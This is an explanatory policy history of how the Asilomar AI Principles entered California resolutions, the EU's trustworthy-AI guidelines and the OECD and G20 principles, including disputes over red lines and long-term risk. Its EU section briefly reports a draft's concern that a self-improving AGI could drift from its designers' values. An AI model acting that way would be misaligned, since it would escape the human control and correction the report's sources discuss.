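| 25 June | Full Assembly | 6 minutes | Adopted, no tally listed |
| 14 August | Senate Judiciary Committee | 31 minutes | 5–0 |
| 30 August | Full Senate | 5 minutes | 39–0 |
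| 7 September | Filed with the Secretary of State | – | – |

Support came from both parties. LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2018) lists 73 of the Legislature's 120 members as sponsors: 52 Democrats, 20 Republicans and one independent.

The four discussions together lasted about an hour. CalMatters lists them without transcripts, and the official history records only actions and votes, so neither shows whether anyone asked about superintelligence or extinction. The public statements suggest that these subjects were not the main reason legislators supported the resolution. When it passed, Kiley mentioned "long-term planning", but he also said that it would help reinforce California's "competitive edge" in AI. The Future of Life Institute's announcement, *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), warned of "dangerous race dynamics" and gave facial recognition, drone surveillance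 and disinformation as examples of AI's effects. It did not mention catastrophic or existential risk, although the institute had written the principles' clause on both.

The California Legislature's resolution *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) reproduces all 23 principles in full, including Principle 21 on "catastrophic or existential risks", Principle 22 on self-improving systems and Principle 23 on superintelligence. The Legislature's own short introductory paragraphs mention none of these three subjects. They cover the progress of AI, the industries it may disrupt and the good it could do if developers make it secure, reliable and consistent with human values.

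Open States lists introduced, enrolled and final versions of the resolution but no amended one, so both houses seem to have accepted the list as Kiley presented it. At Asilomar, each principle had needed 90% support on its own, whereas California senators voted on the whole list at once. A senator who cared about the two privacy principles but thought superintelligence was a fantasy still had little reason to vote no. The result is strong evidence that the Legislature approved of the list, but much weaker evidence that its members were worried about catastrophic risk.

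### What a concurrent resolution does

ACR 215 is a concurrent resolution, not a law. Under California's constitution, the Legislature can make law only by passing a bill, which goes to the governor to sign or veto. A concurrent resolution needs only the approval of both houses and does not go to the governor. Legislators use these resolutions to adopt joint rules, name stretches of highway, and formally state an opinion.

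ACR 215 has two operative clauses. In the first, the Legislature "expresses its support" for the principles as guiding values for the development of AI and for related public policy. The only action the resolution requires is in the second, which directs the Assembly's chief clerk to send copies to Kiley for him to distribute.

If a San Francisco company had started work in October 2018 on a system designed to rewrite its own code, with no safety measures, it would have been acting against Principle 22, which the Legislature had just endorsed. But no state official could have fined the company for that, and no court could have used the resolution to order it to stop. If the Legislature had enacted the same sentence as law, a judge would have had to decide what "strict safety and control measures" meant, a question the Legislature didn't have to settle to pass ACR 215.

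The institute announced that "the State of California" had adopted "legislation". This overstated the result, because the governor and the state's agencies had played no part. The institute acknowledged in the same announcement that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations".

The unanimous vote is also less impressive because the resolution had no legal force. It cost companies nothing and did not have to go through a fiscal committee, so hardly anyone had a reason to lobby against it. It did give supporters of later bills a position they could cite as the Legislature's own.

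### Attempts to build on it

In late 2018 Kiley told Techwire that the Legislature would look at how to build on the resolution. He named three senators, from both parties, who had been receptive to the principles. He thought the timing was good because the Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight body, had just published a report on AI that mentioned ACR 215.

Kiley's next proposal, Assembly Bill 459 of 2019, asked a planned commission to recommend minimum standards for the state's own use of AI, on subjects such as accountability, security, privacy, bias and job losses. In a statement printed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2019), Kiley wrote that the bill "builds on ACR 215", which he called only a first step. However, almost every set of AI principles covered the listed subjects, and none of them is a longer-term issue.

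The plan also depended on another bill to create the commission. The Assembly passed that bill, which Kiley co-sponsored, but it died after a committee held it on 30 August 2019, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence in State Government Services Commission* (2019).

The Future of Life Institute had encouraged other governments to follow California's example. When it testified in Vermont in 2021, however, it endorsed the OECD's AI principles, and said that some dangers "get shunted aside". Dozens of national governments, including the United States, already supported the OECD's principles, which probably made them easier to recommend to a state. But the OECD's principles did not mention catastrophic or existential risk at the time, so a state that adopted them would have lacked the clauses that made the Asilomar list unusual.

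### The second attempt in 2023

On 12 June 2023 another Republican Assembly member, Josh Hoover, introduced ACR 96, which had almost the same text as ACR 215. The main change was the number of signatories, which it gave as 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others. The institute was still reporting the same totals in 2026, so the list had apparently stopped growing by the time of Hoover's resolution.

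AI had become a much bigger political subject since 2018. ChatGPT had been out for six months, and on 30 May 2023 researchers and the heads of several AI companies had signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), the staff analysis of ACR 96, quoted that statement in full but noted that the measure "does not speak specifically to the existential threat" in the statement.

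This is hard to reconcile with Principle 21, which names existential risks and which the same analysis had printed a page earlier, though the committee may have meant only that the resolution did not mention extinction. The committee presented the principles as a guide to decisions about facial recognition, licence plate readers, social media algorithms and automated decisions. It also wrote that they were intended to put people's wellbeing ahead of corporate profits, although none of the 23 principles mentions profits. No organisation, including the Future of Life Institute, registered support for or opposition to ACR 96.

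The committee approved ACR 96 10–0 and sent it to the consent calendar, a list of uncontroversial measures that a house passes without debate. The Assembly adopted it 74–0 on 14 August, with six members absent, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2023). The Senate referred it to its Judiciary Committee on 23 August.

Sources disagree about whether the resolution was enacted. AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as enacted on 30 November 2024. CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023) marks it as failed and shows no action after the referral.

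CalMatters is right. A concurrent resolution must pass both houses, and the Senate did not vote on ACR 96. ACR 96 also has no resolution chapter number, which the Secretary of State assigns when a resolution passes; ACR 215, which did pass, became Resolution Chapter 206. The date in AGORA's entry, 30 November 2024, probably explains the mistake. California's constitution ends each two-year session at midnight on 30 November of the even-numbered year, so ACR 96 lapsed that day with everything else still awaiting a vote.

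### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

The Legislature did endorse a different list that August, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a white paper that the White House had published in October 2022. It did so through Senate Concurrent Resolution 17 (SCR 17), by the Democratic senator Bill Dodd. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its analysis that the resolution's provisions follow the Blueprint's principles. The Assembly adopted SCR 17 on the same day as ACR 96. On 23 August, the Secretary of State filed SCR 17 and the Senate sent ACR 96 to committee.

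| | ACR 215 (2018) | ACR 96 (2023) | SCR 17 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles endorsed | 23 from Asilomar | 23 from Asilomar | 5 from the White House |
| Do they name catastrophic risk? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What the Legislature would express | Support | Support | Commitment to "examining and implementing" them |
| Senate vote | 39–0 | None | 33–0 |
| Outcome | Resolution Chapter 206 | Lapsed | Resolution Chapter 135 |

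The Blueprint's five principles cover safe and effective systems, protection from discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and the option of dealing with a human instead. A tenant wrongly rejected by a screening program could cite nearly all of them, while someone worried about a system that improves itself beyond its developers' control could cite only the general principle on safety.

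SCR 17 also makes a firmer commitment than ACR 215. According to the text on LegiScan, the Legislature promised to examine and implement the Blueprint's principles in its own legislation and policies on automated systems. The promise has no more legal force than the support in ACR 215, but people can ask whether legislators kept it.

The Assembly passed both resolutions on the same day, with no recorded vote against ACR 96. SCR 17 had started in the Senate in January and needed only the Assembly's approval, whereas ACR 96 reached the Senate in mid-August. Senators still had more than a year to take up ACR 96, but they had little to gain because the Legislature had already endorsed the same principles in 2018. This history does not show that the Legislature preferred a list about present harms to one that also mentioned extinction.

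### References in later bills

The long-term clauses became useful to California lawmakers in 2024, when they considered Senate Bill 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to take precautions against harms such as mass-casualty weapons and very costly cyberattacks. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis for the bill's April hearing, cited the Legislature's endorsement of the Asilomar Principles through ACR 215. ACR 96 was still waiting for a hearing in that committee.

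The analysis summarised the principles on longer-term issues as advice not to presume what AI can or cannot do, to take it seriously, and to "recognize that its risks are potentially catastrophic or existential". The committee added emphasis to the last few words. Principle 21 does not specify the size of the risk. The summary also omitted that principle's duty to plan and did not mention self-improving systems or superintelligence.

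The analysis cited ACR 215 in support of a bill that already existed, so the citation does not show that ACR 215 inspired SB 1047. The bill's sponsors included the Center for AI Safety's political arm and Encode Justice, which had their own reasons for wanting it. The analysis also quoted the 2023 statement on extinction and the institute's letter calling for a pause in AI training. Unlike ACR 215, SB 1047 would have imposed costs, and a coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

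The resolution, ACR 215, appears in the legislative record of one bill that became law. Assembly Bill 316, which Newsom signed in October 2025, prevents companies sued over harm caused by AI from arguing that the AI acted autonomously. In its June 2025 analysis of the bill, the Senate Judiciary Committee reused most of its 2024 passage on ACR 215. It called the recognition of catastrophic or existential risks a "key admonition from these principles". The committee put its wording of the admonition in quotation marks, but that wording is its own summary from 2024 and does not appear in the Asilomar list.

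The choice of principle is also odd. AB 316 is about who is responsible for harm, so Principle 9, which gives designers and builders of advanced AI a responsibility for the moral implications of its use, would have been much more relevant. Both analyses carry the same staff member's initials, which suggests that both references came from one person's standard background text.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *CalCompute* (2025) analyzes an early version of Senate Bill 53, which later that year became California's law on catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI models. It describes SB 1047 as the precedent and gives the governor's reasons for vetoing that bill, but it does not mention ACR 215, the 2018 resolution endorsing the Asilomar Principles, or the principles themselves. If that endorsement had been an important foundation for SB 53, the committee would have had good reason to mention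 it.

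## How the principles reached the European Union's ethics guidelines

The Asilomar Principles reached the European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines only as part of a summary, whereas California's Legislature endorsed them word for word. Academics condensed the Asilomar list and five other lists into five general principles. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, had appointed an expert group to write the guidelines, and this group revised those five principles. Both groups cited their sources, so readers can check what each left out.

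### The Commission's ethics advisers

The first EU text on the path from the principles to the guidelines was the *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems*, dated 9 March 2018, by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies. The group, 15 academics who specialise in the ethics of science and technology, advises the Commission. It called work on AI ethics a "patchwork of disparate initiatives" and feared "ethics shopping", in which developers move to places with lower standards. It cited IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, the Partnership on AI and the Montreal draft, and described the work behind the Asilomar Principles as "one of the leading initiatives".

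The advisers then proposed nine principles of their own: human dignity; autonomy; responsibility; justice, equity and solidarity; democracy; the rule of law and accountability; security and safety; privacy; and sustainability. They said these came from the EU's treaties and Charter of Fundamental Rights, which is plausible for most of them.

However, the advisers appear to have borrowed one clause from the Asilomar principles. Under Principle 16, humans should "choose how and whether to delegate decisions" to AI systems. The advisers wanted technology to respect people's ability to "choose whether, when and how to delegate decisions" to it. The Charter has no such clause, and the advisers had cited the Asilomar list three pages earlier.

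Nothing in the nine principles comes from Asilomar's five longer-term principles, and none of the nine mentions AGI, superintelligence or catastrophic risk. The principle of autonomy touches on loss of control by calling for systems predictable enough for users to "intervene or terminate them". The principle of sustainability covers the preconditions for life on Earth but gives priority to protecting the environment.

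The advisers also urged the Commission to start a broad public process that would lead to a shared ethical framework. The Commission's call for experts came out the same day, 9 March, so officials must have planned the expert group before the advisers published their request. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the group for the Commission, later described its workings in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

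### How AI4People reduced 47 principles to five

AI4People was a project of Atomium, a European institute for science, media and democracy, and began at the European Parliament in February 2018. The Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi chaired its committee of 12 experts. *AI4People—An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) compared six existing lists of principles because the committee did not want to add another.

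| Document | Principles counted |
|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles | 18 |
| European Group on Ethics statement | 9 |
| Montreal Declaration, 2017 draft | 7 |
| Ethically Aligned Design, version 2 | 5 |
| House of Lords committee report | 5 |
| Partnership on AI's tenets | 3 |
| Total | 47 |

The Asilomar figure excludes the five principles on research issues, and the Partnership's excludes five tenets that are mostly about the organisation itself. According to *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019), each document chosen had to be less than three years old, concern AI's effects on society as a whole, and come from a reputable organisation with many kinds of stakeholder and at least national scope. The Toronto Declaration and the Universal Guidelines are not in the sample, so neither could reach the EU by this route.

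The committee compared the 47 principles with the four that are standard in medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (doing no harm), autonomy and justice. It found that the four covered nearly everything except the need to understand how AI systems work and to hold someone responsible for the way they work, so it added a fifth principle, "explicability", to cover both.

Floridi and colleagues found the overlap "impressive and reassuring". The later paper's table shows 27 matches out of a possible 30 between the six documents and the five principles. However, the principles are so broad that a high score was almost guaranteed. Nearly any warning about a technology is a warning about harm, so "do no harm" would fit even lists that disagreed about which harms mattered. The papers also describe no coding procedure that another team could repeat.

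The loss of detail is clearest in Asilomar's longer-term principles. Floridi and colleagues kept the name of Principle 19 in the heading of their section on non-maleficence, "Privacy, Security and 'Capability Caution'", but changed its meaning a little. At Asilomar it was advice about what to believe, but they cited it among warnings against misusing AI, alongside warnings about an arms race and recursive self-improvement. In the 2019 paper, Floridi and Cowls kept "Capability Caution" in the heading but cut the only words that explained it.

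The committee put Principle 23 in a different category, beneficence, and quoted its title, "common good", as an example. It did not mention that the principle limits the purposes for which anyone may develop superintelligence. Principle 21, on catastrophic and existential risks, does not appear in the discussion, although it was one of the 47 principles.

Asilomar's Principle 22 requires strict safety and control measures for a laboratory building a system to rewrite its own code. The summary "do no harm" is consistent with that requirement, but nobody could infer the requirement from it. It gives the laboratory only the guidance it would give a maker of hospital booking software.

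### The expert group and its sources

The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) in June 2018. Its 52 members came from companies, universities and civil society, and the Commission asked them to write ethics guidelines first and then policy recommendations.

Several members of the expert group that wrote the guidelines had worked on the earlier texts. Floridi was a member, as were three of his co-authors on the AI4People paper: Virginia Dignum, Francesca Rossi of IBM, and Raja Chatila, who also chaired IEEE's ethics initiative. Access Now, which had helped lead the drafting of the Toronto Declaration, had a representative in the group.

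According to Smuha, a representative of the European Group on Ethics presented its statement at the first meeting of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) in June, giving the AI HLEG its first theoretical input. AI4People had a greater influence on the AI HLEG. The AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), published on 18 December, uses all five of the project's principles and acknowledges that AI4People had "proposed and justified" them. A footnote lists the documents behind them, starting with the Asilomar Principles. The draft also adopts the word "explicability", and another footnote notes that the usual term in the literature is "explainability" and credits Floridi and colleagues with the alternative.

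The draft's citations on particular sentences, its use of a rare word, and the four authors it shares with AI4People leave no reasonable doubt that AI4People influenced it. The evidence for Asilomar's influence is much weaker, because the AI HLEG may have used only the summary. The AI HLEG did not check the summary closely, since the draft mentions 36 principles besides the nine from the European Group on Ethics, and the correct number is 38.

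Under "Do no Harm", the draft covers privacy, discrimination, manipulation, political polarisation, vulnerable people, animals and the environment, but does not mention capability caution, an arms race or self-improvement. The parts of non-maleficence that had come only from Asilomar were gone from the principles within a month of the AI4People paper's publication, although some of the same subjects appeared later in the draft, in a list of concerns.

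### Five principles become four, and ten requirements become seven

The Commission received more than 500 comments on the draft by 1 February 2019, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). The AI HLEG published the final Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI on 8 April.

Both versions have three levels: abstract principles, requirements that put them into practice, and a list of questions that a developer can answer. If a bank uses AI to assess loans, for example, the principle of explicability leads to a requirement of transparency, and then to questions such as whether the bank can explain a refusal to the customer.

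| Level | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Beneficence | – |
| Principle | Non-maleficence | Prevention of harm |
| Principle | Autonomy | Respect for human autonomy |
| Principle | Justice | Fairness |
| Principle | Explicability | Explicability |
| Requirement | Human oversight; respect for human autonomy | Human agency and oversight |
| Requirement | Robustness; safety | Technical robustness and safety |
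| Requirement | Respect for privacy; data governance | Privacy and data governance |
| Requirement | Transparency | Transparency |
| Requirement | Non-discrimination; design for all | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| Requirement | – | Societal and environmental well-being |
| Requirement | Accountability | Accountability |

The group merged most of the requirements. Its most important change to the principles was dropping beneficence, which Smuha names as one of the group's most controversial points without giving the arguments on either side. One possible objection to beneficence is that a duty to do good is much harder to meet than a duty to avoid harm. For example, the maker of a harmless phone game with no clear benefit could satisfy "prevention of harm" but would struggle to prove beneficence. Some of the principle's content survived in the new requirement on societal and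 environmental well-being.

### The dispute over red lines

The AI HLEG asked two members to define uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They were Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando. In *No red lines*, Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that he and Bergmann had held workshops and produced a list. It included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that conceal what they are.

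According to the law firm Freshfields, a leaked early draft of the guidelines contained a list titled "Red Lines for the application of AI", which covered applications that "should not happen on EU-territory". The December draft listed similar subjects as "critical concerns". Members "did not reach agreement" on how much concern these subjects deserved, according to a notice above them, and asked the public for its opinion.

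The draft was still quite firm in places. A section on fundamental rights stated that governments should never subject citizens to systematic scoring. On autonomous weapons, the AI HLEG supported a European Parliament resolution calling for a common legal position on human control, although the draft also suggested that such weapons could reduce civilian casualties.

The final guidelines present the critical concerns as examples in the last section, after the assessment list. Klöver and Fanta report that the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable" do not appear in the text. Metzinger told them that the text contained "no more non-negotiable ethical principles".

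That goes too far, because, as Smuha points out, the final text says that some fundamental rights and related principles, such as human dignity, "are absolute and cannot be subject to a balancing exercise". If no ethically acceptable compromise exists, the system "should not proceed in that form". Metzinger's complaint is much stronger when it is about particular uses of AI. Suppose a city wanted to score its residents on their behaviour. A red line against citizen scoring would have ruled this out. Under the final guidelines, the city could argue that its scheme respected dignity, and would itself judge whether that argument was good enough.

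### Who removed them

Metzinger blamed the industry representatives, who he said had pushed to delete the term from the whole document. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member, gave a similar account. She named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology lobby group Digitaleurope, who declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta.

By one count, 23 of the expert group's 52 members (44%) came from companies such as Nokia, Google and IBM. Including lobby associations, the total was 26, or half the group. Only four members were experts in ethics, and ten organisations worked on consumer protection and civil rights.

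Smuha replied that the group adopted its documents by consensus, so no one set of stakeholders could impose its views on the others. Each member could also refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion, but all signed, including Metzinger.

This is a good answer to the charge that industry wrote the guidelines, but a poor one to the charge that industry removed something from them, because a rule that stops any group from imposing a clause also makes it easy to block one. The rules allowed a vote if the members could not reach consensus, but if all 26 industry representatives had opposed the red lines, the other 26 members could not have outvoted them.

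Metzinger called the text he signed "a compromise of which I am not proud", but also the best in the world on the subject. In an article reprinted in part by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he also dismissed "trustworthy AI" as conceptual nonsense, arguing that only people can be trustworthy. The AI HLEG had tried to answer that criticism in the final version by explaining that trust must extend to the people and organisations around a system. More broadly, he accused companies of "ethics washing", meaning that they prolong debates about ethics to delay laws.

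A month after the guidelines were released, Floridi defended them in *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI*. He accepted that they were not very original, but thought originality would have been surprising after half a century of discussion. With more than 70 frameworks available, companies could choose whichever one justified what they already did, and he argued that the guidelines gave them a common standard in the EU. He also thought that ethics could be used to guide new laws and to recommend against some things the law allows. He disclosed that Google, which also had a member in the group, had funded some of his research.

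These arguments address the objection that the guidelines were useless because they were voluntary, but they do not explain why a voluntary text could not include a short list of things to avoid. Smuha's reply to the charge of ethics washing is more convincing. The Commission had told the group to write non-binding guidelines, and in June 2019 the same 52 experts recommended that the Commission explore binding rules for the critical concerns.

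Most of the red lines later gained some legal force. The EU's AI Act of 2024 prohibits some forms of social scoring, restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places, and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It does not cover military systems, including autonomous weapons. Deleting the term in 2019 therefore did not keep the subjects out of later law, although it may have slowed the debate.

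### The passage on longer-term concerns

The December draft's list of critical concerns ended with a subsection called "Potential longer-term concerns", which a second notice described as "highly controversial" among the members. The subsection gave three examples of developments that might be very unlikely but extremely harmful: artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents (systems that form their own moral judgements and act on them), and AGI that improves itself without supervision.

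According to the draft's footnotes, conscious machines might suffer in large numbers and might need rights. AGI that repeatedly built more powerful successors "might lose alignment with human values", even if its designers had carefully built those values in, because nothing would guarantee that its goals stayed the same. The draft said that research on such systems should follow safety conditions and an ethics of risk. It also recommended spending money to reduce uncertainty about long-term risks.

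This part of the draft resembles Asilomar's Principles 21 and 22 in substance, but it probably did not come from them. The AI4People summary had left them out, and "recursively self-improving" was a common phrase in writing about AGI. The first example also suggests a different source. The Asilomar conference had narrowly rejected a principle on machine consciousness, whereas Metzinger had written for years about the danger of creating machines that suffer. He told Klöver and Fanta that he and others had raised these dangers in the section. The longer-term concerns thus entered the draft through individual members of the group, while the principles reached through the official list of sources did not include them.

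The draft said that the probability of such events might be "very low", but this was a guess, because it also compared them to "black swans", which it defined as events whose probability nobody can calculate scientifically. The draft's argument for research was better, because spending money to find out more makes sense whether the risk is large or negligible.

AGI and artificial moral agents caused more discussion than any other point, and Smuha reports that members argued about them until the last hour of the last meeting. Most members accepted that someone should assess long-term risks, but they could not agree on whether these two were examples. The public comments were just as divided.

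The final guidelines have a much shorter passage at the end of the critical concerns. Its main text no longer names the three examples and calls only for regular assessment of long-term concerns. A footnote says that some members see strong AI, artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and "super intelligence" as possible examples, but that "many others consider this unrealistic" (as translated in Klöver and Fanta). Klöver and Fanta wrote that the section had "disappeared completely" apart from this footnote, which slightly overstates the loss. However, the change was large for a laboratory trying to build AGI, because the December draft had told it to observe safety conditions and the final text gave no advice specific to such laboratories.

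Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about risks from advanced AI, helped Metzinger with some of the writing towards the end. Häggström (2019) wrote in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* that none of this text survived. He shared Metzinger's disappointment and quoted Metzinger's view that the "genuine normative substance" on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies "has been destroyed". Both men praised the guidelines' basis in European rights.

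Häggström also agreed with Metzinger's criticism of industry, but companies are a less likely explanation here than for the red lines. Smuha, who attended the discussions, wrote that the divisions over AGI often did not follow stakeholder groups. Klöver and Fanta, relying on their interviews with members of the group, reported that two academics, Dignum and Floridi, had threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in the document. Floridi's published defence of the guidelines does not discuss AGI or the deleted text.

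If the report is right, the chair and a co-author of the AI4People paper opposed the passage a few months after they had listed recursive self-improvement among the dangers in the Asilomar text. These positions are consistent, since someone can accurately record that another group worries about self-improving AI and still think the worry is unrealistic. But they do show that a principle's inclusion among the 47 meant little.

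### Was the AI4People framework "fully adopted"?

On its website, the AI4People Institute says that the AI HLEG "fully adopted" its ethical framework and that its work is "at the origin of the regulatory process that led to the AI Act".

As far as the principles are concerned, the first claim is almost true of the December draft but not of the final guidelines, which dropped beneficence and renamed three of the other four. The framework also included 20 recommendations to governments and others, such as a new EU agency to supervise AI products and a fund to help workers adjust, which ethics guidelines for developers could not have adopted. The people involved had earlier described the influence more modestly. Floridi had written that AI4People's research "informed" the guidelines, and Floridi and Cowls wrote in 2019 that the guidelines had "largely adopted" the five principles, which is a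 fair description of the final text.

The claim about the AI Act is harder to defend. The institute says it started work before any government had addressed the risks of AI, but the European Parliament had asked the Commission to prepare rules on robotics in February 2017, a year before AI4People began. The heads of the EU's governments had also asked for a European approach to AI before the Commission published its strategy in April 2018. AI4People's paper came out that November, when the expert group had been meeting for five months. The project influenced the wording of one important document in a process that others had begun.

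### The guidelines in the AI Act

Recital 27 of the AI Act refers directly to the guidelines. It lists and briefly explains the "seven non-binding ethical principles" that the AI HLEG developed, which are the guidelines' seven requirements. Floridi had also called them principles in a 2019 figure caption. The recital includes neither the four principles that came from AI4People nor the word "explicability". It uses "explainability" instead when explaining transparency.

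Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law and help courts interpret it, but they do not create duties. According to this one, people should apply the seven principles "when possible" in the design and use of AI models, and the principles should serve as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct. A company that ignored the principle on environmental well-being would break the Act only if it also violated one of the Act's articles, some of which turn similar ideas, such as human oversight and transparency, into binding rules for high-risk systems.

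The recital also says that people should be able to control and oversee AI systems appropriately. That could apply to a very powerful system, but the recital does not mention the longer-term concerns in the guidelines' last section. The Act's separate rules on systemic risk do not depend on those concerns either. A chain of citations connects the recital to Asilomar through the guidelines, the December draft and the AI4People paper, but none of the recital's wording is distinctive enough to show that anything from the Asilomar list reached it.

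## How the principles reached the OECD, the G20 and UNESCO

The European Commission's expert group named the Asilomar Principles among the sources for its draft. The OECD's Recommendation on AI, which ministers adopted in May 2019, cites no non-governmental principles, so evidence that they influenced it has to come from the people who prepared it and from its wording. Any influence would have extended well beyond the OECD, because the G20 adopted the OECD's principles within weeks and UNESCO's experts worked from them the following year.

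### How an OECD recommendation is made

An OECD recommendation is soft law, but countries that accept it make a political commitment to try to follow it. A committee of delegates from member countries begins the work. For AI, this was the Committee on Digital Economy Policy, which formed an informal expert group in 2018 to do the "foundational work", according to the OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024). Delegates then negotiate a draft. The Council, where every member country has a seat, adopts it by consensus, so a determined government can block a clause that an expert proposed.

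In May 2018, the committee decided to form the group, known as AIGO. The OECD (2024) describes its task as scoping principles "to foster trust in and adoption of AI". With that brief, the group had more reason to discuss biased or unreliable products, which put customers off, than whether anyone should build superintelligence.

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) hosted one of AIGO's four meetings, and the last took place at the World Government Summit in Dubai in February 2019. The committee approved a draft in March, and ministers adopted the Recommendation on 22 May.

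### Who sat on AIGO

The OECD lists 55 members. Most of them came in national delegations, although some of these delegates were academics rather than officials.

| Route into the group | Members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| National delegations | 31 | Osamu Sudoh (Japan), Jim Kurose (United States) |
| European Commission | 2 | Irina Orssich |
| Business advisory body | 4 | Staff of IBM and Microsoft |
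| Trade union advisory body | 2 | Christina Colclough (UNI Global Union) |
| Civil society advisory council | 2 | Marc Rotenberg (EPIC) |
| Advisory body for the technical community | 1 | Konstantinos Karachalios (IEEE) |
| Invited experts | 13 | Jack Clark (OpenAI), Verity Harding (DeepMind) |

Three organisations behind principle sets therefore had a member in the group: IEEE, UNI Global Union and EPIC, which had promoted the Universal Guidelines. A second IEEE official was among the contributors, and the chair of one of IEEE's ethics standards helped the subgroups. OpenAI had published its charter in April 2018, a few months before the first meeting, and IBM and Microsoft had helped to found the Partnership on AI. Nobody on the list represented the Future of Life Institute, the Université de Montréal, Amnesty International or Access Now.

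Japan was particularly well placed to influence the text. Sudoh chaired the expert bodies behind both of the Japanese government's lists of principles, and an official from the communications ministry's research institute also contributed. Sixteen of the OECD's 36 member countries had nobody in the group, so the committee's negotiations were their first real chance to change the text.

### What the adopted text kept and left out

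The OECD says that AIGO's deliberations produced a common understanding of what an AI system is and a framework for the stages of a system's life, from design to operation. Both appear in the Recommendation, which applies its principles "throughout the AI system lifecycle". Beyond this, the OECD says only that AIGO's work "informed" the draft, so the delegates may have written much of it.

The five principles cover inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency, safety, and accountability. Five further recommendations to governments cover research, data, regulation, jobs and international cooperation. UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), a working paper for its experts, reprints most of this text.

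Under the safety principle, AI systems should work properly "in conditions of normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions", and should not pose an "unreasonable safety risk". This is the language of product safety law, so the drafters could have written it without any set of AI principles. European rules had long judged a product by its normal or reasonably foreseeable use, and American vehicle law concerns "unreasonable" risk.

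The principle's wording suits a warehouse robot, whose maker can list the ways staff will use and misuse it, test each one, and weigh the remaining danger against the cost of removing it. The wording is much less useful to a laboratory training a system to rewrite its own code. Developers must manage risks continuously, including during development, but nobody can list the foreseeable uses of a system whose abilities nobody can predict. The principle mentions risks to do with "privacy, digital security, safety and bias", but includes nothing to suggest that the laboratory faces a larger danger than the robot's maker.

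Four texts already had much stronger wording on human control: the Japanese ministry's principle of controllability, the termination obligation in the Universal Guidelines for AI, IEEE's chapter on AGI and UNI's fourth principle. AIGO, the OECD's expert group on AI, included people with ties to each of the four. Yet in its 2019 Recommendation, the OECD called only for safeguards "such as capacity for human determination", where appropriate to the context. It did not add a rule on overriding and decommissioning systems until 2024.

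Long-term effects received less attention. The principles and recommendations use "long-term" to describe public investment and expertise, but never a risk. The omission was not due to ignorance, since OpenAI's charter has a section on long-term safety and OpenAI's policy director attended the discussions. He may not have raised the subject, or others may have rejected it.

Some clauses match what particular members wanted. The Recommendation calls for "a fair transition for workers", and UNI's seventh principle calls for a "just transition", but unions had used that phrase in climate policy for years and labour ministries knew it well. Another clause promotes consensus-based global technical standards, which IEEE develops, but a representative of ISO, a rival standards body, also helped the subgroups. IEEE had made well-being a general principle in 2017, but the OECD had been publishing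 its own well-being statistics since 2011. The phrase most likely to have been borrowed is "human determination", which the Universal Guidelines used first and for which Rotenberg had lobbied.

The Recommendation's most prominent phrase, "trustworthy AI", probably came from another governmental text. The Commission's expert group had used it in the title of its draft guidelines in December 2018, and two Commission officials were members of AIGO.

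### The G20 takes over the text

Forty-two countries accepted the Recommendation in May: the OECD's 36 members, plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania (AIhub, *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). They included the United States but not China (Agence Europe, *OECD adopts recommendation on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence*, 2019).

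Japan held the G20 presidency in 2019. In June, ministers attached the G20 AI Principles to a statement on trade and the digital economy, and the leaders welcomed them at the Osaka summit. The OECD describes the principles as "drawn from" its Recommendation, and they are almost entirely copied from it. UNESCO's working paper treats the two texts as identical, joining their names with an equals sign.

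The G20 "supports" the five principles but only "takes note" of the five recommendations to governments, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging that they exist. G20 governments therefore supported the idea that developers should manage risk, without agreeing to fund research or help displaced workers.

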